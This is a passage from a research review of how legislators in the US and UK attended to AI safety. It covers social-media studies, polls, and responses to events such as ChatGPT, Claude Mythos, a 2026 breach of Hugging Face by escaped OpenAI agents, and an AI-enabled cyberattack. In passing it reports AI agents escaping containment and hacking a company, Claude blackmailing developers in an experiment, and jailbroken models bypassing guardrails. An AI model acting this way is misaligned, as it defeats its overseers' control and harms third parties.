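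Schiff wanted to know whether the way people describe AI matters as well as how much they talk about it. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three issue frames, or ways of presenting the subject. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity. The ethics frame covers topics such as bias, inequality, transparency, human rights and safety. The competition frame is about the contest with other countries, mainly China. A message could have more than one frame or none.

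About 19% of the public's posts used the innovation frame and 5% used the ethics frame. In Congress, each frame appeared in 28% of AI posts over the whole period, but the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half of those posts by the end of 2019. The public's use of the ethics frame grew only from 5–6% to 8%.

Schiff first compared each pair of groups within the same week. The table shows how much one group's output changed, relative to its weekly average, when the other group's output rose by one standard deviation, a typical weekly swing. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

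| Relationship tested | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | +22.4%* | +20.2%* | +13.1% | +3.7% |
| *New York Times* on Congress | +13.1%* | +18.0%* | +13.6% | +3.7% |
| Congress on public | +2.4%* | +1.7%* | +2.8% | +1.4% |
| Congress on *New York Times* | +8.5%* | +9.0%* | +6.1% | +1.2% |

The contrast between 22.4% and 2.4% is less convincing than it looks as evidence for Schiff's view that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress. Congress posted about AI only six or seven times in an average week, so its numbers varied a lot, while the public's 31,000 weekly posts were probably much steadier in percentage terms. The same correlation would then produce a large percentage for Congress and a small one for the public. The two results are also about equally significant (p = 0.003 and p = 0.002), as we would expect if they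 reflect a single correlation.

The vector autoregression, which uses two weeks of history and includes all three groups at once, is better evidence of who leads whom. It also showed the public leading Congress, but not the reverse. The newspaper's lead over Congress was smaller and borderline. Public activity accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress's own momentum, the press and everything else accounted for the rest. In absolute terms the effect is tiny, at most 1.5 extra posts a week from all of Congress.

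When Schiff repeated the analysis for each frame, the public led Congress on innovation but not on ethics or competition. Schiff suggests that members may listen only to messages they already favour, or that the public may be keener on AI's benefits than worried about its ethics. Either explanation would give less reason to expect public alarm alone to influence Congress.

There is no clear evidence that the public influenced members of Congress on ethics, but the data were thin. Members posted 413 times with an ethics frame in three years, fewer than three times a week. The same-week estimate of 13.1% is well over half the size of the one for innovation, and with so few posts, chance could account for the difference. Schiff acknowledges that some of the ethics results came close to significance and that the public might have some influence. The claim that the public has no special role on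 ethics is sound, because nothing suggests that its influence was stronger there than elsewhere, but the data do not show that it had no influence.

Members of Congress took up AI ethics much faster than the public did, so public concern doesn't explain their interest. Academics and civil society groups had been pressing the issue for years, and members may have heard about it directly from them. If so, legislators' attention to a technical risk can grow without widespread public interest.

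It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI safety. Safety was only one item in the ethics frame, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later. The "public" were people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom probably worked in technology or were promoting it. The study period ended three years before ChatGPT, and the models did not include elections or focusing events. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups such as party supporters did to a modest degree.

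### What state legislators follow

State legislatures pass most American AI laws, so what catches their members' attention matters at least as much. *Bottom Up?* (2026), published in the *Journal of Politics*, analyses more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state legislators, members of Congress, local and national media, and members of the public in several states. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each tweet's topic, then used time series methods to see whose shifts in attention state legislators followed.

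State legislators consistently responded to what members of Congress were discussing and to the concerns of the public in their own state. Regional media had a moderate influence. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), an account by CSMaP, the New York University centre that did the research, adds that partisans who follow state politics closely were the most influential part of the public. The researchers found no substantial effect from Presidents Trump or Biden, or from national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

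The study covers policy topics in general, and AI was a minor subject in both years. Like Schiff's study, it is weak evidence of cause, because an event such as a local factory closure can prompt posts from residents, reporters and legislators alike. But its 122 million messages from two different presidencies are much stronger evidence than 1,477 posts from Congress. If AI safety follows the same pattern as other subjects, a story in a regional newspaper or a group of committed constituents would do more to interest a state legislator than a national television report. Attention would also spread from Congress to the states, so a hearing in Washington could raise interest in states that have never held one. A randomised experiment by Schiff and Schiff, who emailed state legislators about AI policy, provides better evidence of cause.

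The evidence from Europe is thinner and mixed. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Holmberg showing that when computers and robotics became a political issue in Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s, voters followed the parties. They also cite Langer and Gruber, who found that in the UK the national media tend to lead the national conversation, while politicians and the press influence each other. The UK finding gives some support to campaigners there who use press clippings along with constituents' emails, but it does not show that either works for AI safety.

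Press coverage also follows what politicians do. The peaks in Shen's misinformation series came from news of government actions, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. In Schiff's data, *New York Times* coverage and congressional posts rose together. A count of newspaper articles in the months before a new law may therefore partly measure the law's own progress.

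### Concern and priority

Americans were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Of the questions in these polls, this one is closest to loss of control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on it. They differed more on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying "too fast".

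YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split between the parties over AI's risks, which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

People can answer these poll questions without giving anything up. Someone can want AI under human control and also want cheaper food, and about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers. The answers therefore don't show what will decide votes, which legislators who hope for re-election need to know.

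Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote in that year's congressional elections, and AI ranked eleventh.

| Issue | All voters | Republican candidate supporters | Democratic candidate supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Healthcare | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration | 59% | 72% | 53% |
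| Gun policy | 45% | 54% | 40% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

*Share calling each issue "very important" to their vote; selected issues*

The 44% overstates how much voters prioritise AI, because they could call any number of issues very important. It also covers every reason for caring about AI, including jobs and data centres. Data centres seem to affect elections more directly. In the same survey, 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8% said they liked them. Another poll, cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. A candidate could respond to much of this concern without mentioning AI safety.

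The 20-point gap between the parties on AI is much smaller than the 51-point gap on climate, so members of both parties can still take up AI without going against their own voters. But when time is short, legislators will usually choose an issue that 84% call very important over one that 44% do. High public concern makes it politically safe for a legislator to act on AI safety, but the Pew figures suggest that few voters would punish one who did not.

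### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If they are right, a campaign could draw legislators' attention to AI safety but away from AI's other problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. The participants came from the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Hoes and Gilardi showed them news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then measured what worried them. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe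 made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not reduce people's other worries. They did not test the effect of years of such headlines, and they did not involve legislators. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

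*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the premises of the distraction argument one by one and similarly finds it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown while discussion of existential risk has increased. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

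A survey respondent can worry about two AI risks at once, but a legislature could have to choose between them, because a committee that spends six weeks on superintelligence cannot spend those weeks on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The parliamentary speech data provide only limited evidence. Speeches about AI and work and speeches about other aspects of AI both increased, so AI as a whole was taking time from other subjects. Nobody appears to have tested whether, within the growing time given to AI, debates on extinction displace debates on present harms.

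Campaigners also disagree about whether it is useful to lead with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that doing so has failed to mobilise the public in a lasting way, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the story to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or communicate on AI, and their test measured public reaction, not what legislators did. Their advice also carries a risk for AI safety, because a public mobilised over jobs may get legislators to debate jobs and nothing else about AI.

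## What AI incidents and new models did to the agenda

Between 2022 and 2026, a series of product launches, warnings and security incidents brought AI to legislators' attention on dates they had not chosen. Each event can serve as a natural experiment, in which something outside a researcher's control creates the difference that a trial would create by random assignment. If attention to AI safety rises soon after an event and nothing else explains the rise, the event probably caused it. Other explanations are hard to rule out, however, because committees plan inquiries months ahead, AI companies brief legislators even when nothing has gone wrong, and by late 2026 the events came only days or weeks apart.

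### ChatGPT and the closed forums of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, Merve Hickok told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws and government expertise to manage AI, as she recalls in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings rose about sevenfold in 2023. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives met senators.

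The forums led to a report that mainly recommended new funding for AI. Bills on election deception, high-risk AI systems and personal data did not become law. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, which kept the press and the public from learning much about the proposals, but they are not neutral because they had objected to the closed format in 2023. Three years later, Senator John Hickenlooper conceded that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

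The release of ChatGPT shows that a new product can raise attention without an accident. Some of the increase lasted, with more than five times as many witnesses in 2025 as in 2022. But the figures are yearly, and OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, so the effects of the two releases cannot be separated. The figures also cover AI as a whole and don't show how much of the extra time went to safety.

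### A hearing with no accident behind it

In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on American leadership in AI, where Representative Krishnamoorthi played a film clip about rogue machines. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports what other members said. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI systems and so create an independent superintelligent actor. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research. Ro Khanna raised outside verification of safety standards, and Seth Moulton proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Dusty Johnson said he suspected many committee members were frightened by what they had heard.

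No accident had prompted these questions. Neal Dunn referred to a recent experiment in which Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, had blackmailed its developers. Tokuda and Johnson addressed their remarks to a witness, Mark Beall. Tokuda took his testimony to mean that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Testimony and laboratory findings were apparently enough to get members of both parties to discuss loss of control in public for at least one afternoon.

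The AI newsletter Transformer described the mood as more grounded and durable than in spring 2023, though the writer admitted this might be wishful thinking. At the time, Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Members of Congress were therefore reacting mainly to what the model could do, before anyone had reported a disaster.

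Nine days later a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Many members openly worried about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Panellist Robert Atkinson, of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Other members asked about fake pornography, government workers' use of chatbots and AI's energy consumption. Eric Burlison, who opened the meeting by praising the industry, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

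Assembling a panel of executives and academics usually takes more than nine days. The subcommittee had therefore probably planned the roundtable before the announcement, and Mythos changed what members discussed there.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic described its briefing as part of regular engagement with Congress, and the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, had already been hosting private roundtables with AI executives. Members also attended another briefing on "jailbroken" models, which have been manipulated to bypass their safety guardrails. After seeing how such models could help someone plan a violent attack, August Pfluger called what he saw "very scary" and Andy Ogles said Congress was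 "light years behind". This demonstration of misuse may have alarmed members as much as Mythos did that month.

On 13 May Anthropic showed committee members Mythos at work. The discussion covered safeguards, safe deployment and America's lead over China in computing power, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Another attendee gave a narrower account in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, saying that members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage and asked which agencies were using the model. The committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed the session. Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee, still planned to hold a hearing.

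The same day, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director at the White House. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), is mostly about how to handle the many software flaws that such models will find. But the members also wrote that the lesson of Mythos went beyond cybersecurity. They asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in AI capabilities, including in weapons-related science and AI research itself, with timely briefings for Congress when a new capability affects national security. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45.

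The letter is the clearest evidence that Mythos itself affected legislators, because the signatories discuss the model by name and ask for a response to what it can do. But they were adding pressure to a process that had already begun. The White House was considering action on AI cybersecurity and the safety of advanced models, but internal disagreements had delayed it, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026).

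Legislators concerned about advanced models did not always support restricting them. In a letter on export controls for these models, published in June, members of Congress warned the Commerce Department about setting a precedent for developers, researchers, users and investors (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They stressed that businesses and public agencies had come to rely on the models.

### The Hugging Face breach

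In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The loss of control was real but limited, and campaigners quickly tried to use it to get Congress to act. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an immediate congressional investigation.

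The most visible responses came in September. On the 3rd, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, cosponsored by Representative Greg Casar, and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His announcement referred to the breach, but OpenAI also released its new model, Astra, the same day.

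The following week Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate its part in the breach. He asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties. The planned speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the breach.

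Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were meanwhile negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If they were right, his warning influenced these senators more than the actions of a thousand AI agents did. But the sources were anonymous, and senators who already knew about the breach may have taken the warning more seriously because of it. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week, and emailed congressional offices on 9 September to ask for safety legislation.

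The talks soon lost momentum:

- On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.
- A day later Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described disputes over how far the bill should go.
- By 15 September the senators were debating a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
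- On 29 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported a standstill. Cruz said a committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

The talks had been expected to produce a bill, but within 19 days they had stalled. All three senators were attentive enough to want some kind of bill, but they could not agree on its content, and the election left them little time. This fits Kingdon's argument that alarm is not enough without an acceptable proposal and a favourable political moment.

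### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took online services down as a precaution, though payments continued. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools.

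How far AI was involved remains uncertain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham at one point said he was confirming "an AI-enabled attack", but that Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested one. Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding.

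In discussing the attack, which may have involved misuse, Burnham also raised the risk of losing control of AI in front of some of the most senior backbenchers in the Commons. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him over the weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

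He also announced a standing Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would cover human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks and public benefit. Together, LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* and IBTimes UK report that he responded to the attack by ordering an urgent investigation, an expert-led review of the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.

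Most of these are government actions, which give little indication of how much MPs themselves cared about AI. The day Burnham gave evidence, Andrew Snowden MP tabled a written question asking what the attack would cost the department, and the minister replied on 3 December that there was no estimate. Neither Snowden nor the minister mentioned AI, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Snowden, at least in this question, treated the attack as a matter of cybersecurity and public money. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, was also due to update Parliament, according to Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*.

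### What was already under way

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, published a report urging the government to legislate on AI because of the serious threats AI poses to human rights. The report appeared two months after the Hugging Face breach, so readers could easily take it for a response.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had begun its work a year before the breach. It took oral evidence on 2 July 2025 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025), although Parliament's record dates the inquiry from 25 July. The call for written evidence closed that September, and the committee held what it called the inquiry's opening session on 29 October. That week its chair, Lord Alton, quoted warnings from Hinton and Stephen Hawking about existential threats from AI (*Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence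 and human rights*, Alton, 2025).

The breach may have influenced the report's wording or how much attention the report received, but it cannot explain why the committee chose the subject. Alex Sobel MP, who introduced a private member's bill in 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, attended the July 2025 session, so he had been hearing evidence on AI regulation for about a year when the incidents made headlines.

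According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by lawyers, the British MP Darren Jones responded to incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence. The British government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models and still had no AI bill of its own.

The time between an event and a response is a poor measure of the event's effect, because so much depends on the calendar.

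| Event | Response | Time between them | What complicates the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | House Oversight hearing, March 2023 | Three to four months | GPT-4 came out the same month |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | House roundtable, 16 April | 9 days | The subcommittee had probably planned it already |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Letter from 35 members, 13 May | 36 days | The White House was already considering action |
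| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Sanders and Casar bill, 3 September | About seven weeks | Congress normally takes a recess in August, and Astra came out the same day |
| DWP attack, late November 2026 | Burnham's evidence, 30 November | A few days | Liaison Committee sessions are normally arranged in advance |

The two quickest responses both took place at meetings that organisers had probably arranged before the event. Ministers may also have been preparing Burnham's Cabinet committee before the attack gave him an occasion to announce it. A government can set up such a committee quickly, but AI was already a priority for Burnham's. It had an AI minister in the Cabinet and a G20 presidency approaching, and the National Cyber Security Centre had warned of AI-assisted attacks earlier that month.

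Several events drew much less response. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos through another company's systems, and the 35 House members gave this a few sentences in a long letter. In the UK, LBC notes that hacks had affected meat suppliers' refrigeration and the fashion retailers Next and Asos before the DWP attack. Nothing suggests that these hacks led to comparable statements in Parliament. Unlike the DWP attack, they hit private companies, and no prime minister had linked them to AI.

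These cases fit Birkland's caution that a harmful event may fail to focus attention. They also suggest that almost any list of focusing events will make incidents look better at drawing attention than they are, because people remember the incidents that legislators discussed and forget the others.

### Whether earlier briefings shaped the response

The names on the May 2026 letter allow a rough test of whether members who had already heard about AI risk were more likely to respond. Transformer singled out remarks by seven members at the June 2025 hearing, and three of them (Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Khanna) signed the letter. That is 43%, compared with 8% of the whole House. At the hearing, Moran had asked about the automation of AI research, which the letter's signers asked the White House to monitor.

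The comparison involves only seven people, chosen because they had said something striking. They may also have spoken at the hearing and signed the letter because they already cared about AI, in which case the hearing changed nothing. The pattern does not hold in the other groups. None of the eight members whose views appear in the account of the April roundtable signed, although several had expressed strong fears four weeks earlier. Pfluger and Ogles did not sign either, although the briefing on jailbroken models had alarmed them. This does not show that the briefings failed, because signatures depend partly on whom the organisers ask, but alarm at a meeting did not reliably lead members to sign the letter, which was the next action available to them.

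Many of the later initiatives came from people who had signed in May. Moran, George Whitesides and Don Beyer became co-chairs of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led a push for a House select committee on AI, a special committee that could compel people to give evidence. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wrote a bill on advanced AI together. Because much of the activity came from the same small group, a count of actions would overstate how far interest had spread.

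Burnham's evidence offers a different kind of support for the idea that preparation matters. He said he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet but was now extremely relieved that he had. According to LBC, he credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising everyone's understanding far above where it was a few months earlier. This plausibly explains how ministers came to see a cyberattack as part of a larger problem. But Burnham was a prime minister praising his own appointment, he was describing ministers rather than MPs, and there is no similar government without an AI minister for comparison.

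Who briefs legislators may also affect what they ask for next. After the Mythos announcement, the companies that built such models gave several of the first briefings, and attendees described discussions about American advantage and agencies' access to the technology. The speakers for Sanders's September briefing were all from outside the companies. The two sets of briefings followed different events and involved different members, so we cannot tell from them whether the choice of speakers affected members' requests.

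### Whether attention lasted

Interest in AI safety was still high in Congress in December 2026, five months after the Hugging Face breach. Sanders told the Senate that month that AI development should be a national emergency. Several bills and drafts were circulating, some bipartisan, but members had not agreed on which ideas should become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They also disagreed on whether federal rules should override state rules.

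Five months is longer than a news story usually lasts, but it does not show that the breach had a lasting effect, because Astra, Coxon's resignation and the midterm elections all followed within four months and each could have revived fading attention. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about a data centre near their home.

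New institutions would be better evidence of a lasting change, because Downs expected them to last after interest faded. The clearest example is the House caucus, which began with more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus can respond to the next incident without waiting for a committee to take an interest, but as an informal group it cannot compel anyone to testify.

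A select committee would have more power, but the idea met resistance in both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own areas. According to WFTV, Hickenlooper proposed a similar body in the Senate, and Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would lose some of its work, said the idea made "no sense". Jones and Baumgartner's work suggests that overlapping committees may increase the supply of information on AI, but here the leaders of those committees also had a reason to oppose a permanent committee on AI.

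Other AI news also competed with AI safety for legislators' attention. From late October, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip sales to China took up a good deal of Congress's time, with a public hearing in December. Members pressed for tighter export controls and promised investigations. This activity would raise a count of speeches about AI, though most of it concerned China's access to chips.

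### What an interrupted time series would need

Researchers can test an event's effect more rigorously with an interrupted time series. They measure attention at regular intervals before and after the event, then estimate whether its level or trend changed at that point. A simple version is:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Y(t) is AI safety's share of speeches or questions in week t, and T is the week of the event. D(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the level and trend before the event. The coefficient c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the weekly trend afterwards. If c is positive, a negative d would mean that the jump fades, as Downs predicts, while a d close to zero would mean that it lasts.

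The model assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the event. Estimating that trend requires weekly data from a long period before the event, preferably a year or more, so that the usual recesses and busy periods appear at least once. In 2026 the events were much closer together. The Hugging Face breach came about 14 weeks after the Mythos announcement. Only about a week separated the Sanders bill and Astra's release from Coxon's resignation, so no model could reliably divide September's activity between them.

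The small number of speeches is another problem. If the average parliament has fewer than ten speeches on AI safety a year, more than four weeks in five will have none, and a single debate would look like a large jump. Researchers could count speeches by month instead of by week, combine several parliaments, or use a statistical model designed for low counts. They would also need to account for the fact that busy weeks tend to follow one another, or their results would look more certain than they are.

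Researchers need a rule for dating each event, and they should choose it before they look at the results. The DWP's services went offline on the evening of Thursday 26 November, according to LBC, and the department announced the disruption on Friday. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate attack, as reported in ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Burnham linked the attack to AI on Monday. In weekly data the event could fall in either of two weeks, and MPs had no official reason to discuss it as an AI incident until the second. Researchers should also choose the list of events in advance, from a record of incidents compiled without parliamentary reactions in mind.

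A comparison series would help to rule out other explanations. For the DWP attack, researchers could compare questions about AI safety with questions about cyberattacks that did not involve AI. If both rose equally, MPs were probably reacting to the loss of services. For Mythos, researchers could use a parliament where few people had heard of it, though one may be hard to find. They could also run the statistical model on dates when nothing happened, to see how often a jump appears by chance.

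Much of the reaction in Congress also took place out of public view. Senators attended nine closed forums in 2023, and the Senate released no comprehensive record of them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI briefed committee staff in classified sessions, House members watched Mythos at a closed meeting, and Sanders arranged another closed meeting for September. A time series of attention based only on speeches and hearings would miss these meetings, and would probably understate attention most in the weeks just after an event. Committees could help by publishing the date, subject and attendance of each closed briefing without disclosing what anyone said.

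## What legislators know about AI and whether it explains their engagement

Andy Burnham credited his AI minister with greatly improving his government's understanding of AI within a few months. Many campaigners assume that legislators neglect AI safety mainly because they know too little about AI. If so, good briefings should raise their attention. But legislators may also stay quiet because the subject does not interest them, voters do not reward it, or party leaders and donors discourage it, and a briefing may do little to change any of these.

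### What legislators know

The clearest UK figure comes from a YouGov poll of 108 MPs in May 2023, published in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. With so few respondents, chance alone could put the true share who felt they understood between about 16% and 30%.

The poll is also old. YouGov conducted it six months after ChatGPT's release, and the 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the Commons. The poll measures how well informed MPs felt, so their answers may reflect confidence as well as knowledge. MPs who felt unsure about AI could still have views on its regulation. In the same poll, only 6% of MPs believed that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, with almost no difference between the main parties (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing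 UK Regulators to Govern AI*).

A later estimate comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots for tasks such as drafting speeches. Their staff knew slightly more.

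This estimate is one campaigner's impression. Nobody tested the parliamentarians, and "somewhat familiar" has no definition. The estimate also covers only people who accepted a meeting. Members with no interest in AI would probably have declined, but so might those who felt they already knew enough, so the estimate could be too high or too low for Parliament as a whole.

The specific beliefs García Martínez encountered are more informative. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, and a staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A briefing can address beliefs like these, but García Martínez doesn't say how many people held them.

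The National Assembly of Zambia surveyed all its MPs and staff before designing AI training. According to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, 59% of respondents indicated an understanding of ethical considerations and 47% of privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training. These figures combine MPs with staff, and respondents who wanted more training would not necessarily attend it.

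The evidence that legislators and their staff use AI is much better than the evidence that they understand it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten American policymakers use AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that members of Congress and their staff use it to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill, and Luna responded that most staff use AI.

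People who use a chatbot daily learn what it can do for them, but they may learn little about loss of control. Using AI can even make warnings about that risk harder to believe. García Martínez found that many parliamentarians and staff had tried AI, been unimpressed, and so struggled to imagine much more powerful systems.

The use of AI also makes speeches a poorer guide to what members know. About one in ten words in UK parliamentary debates now come from AI, up from almost none in 2024, according to The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, which used detection software. In June Steve Yemm MP asked whether technology was serving society or society was serving technology companies. The software flagged his whole speech as AI-written, and Yemm acknowledged that his office uses such tools to prepare speeches. More than half of MPs barely use AI to write speeches, but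 researchers can no longer assume that a fluent speech about AI reflects what the member or even their staff know.

### Staff and time

According to García Martínez, an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some peers have none. The figure for MPs is roughly right but a little low, since the collection of essays that includes Williamson's *AI in parliaments* mentions 3,500 MPs' staff, or five to six per MP. Most of the staff García Martínez met wanted to learn more about AI but often said they had no time.

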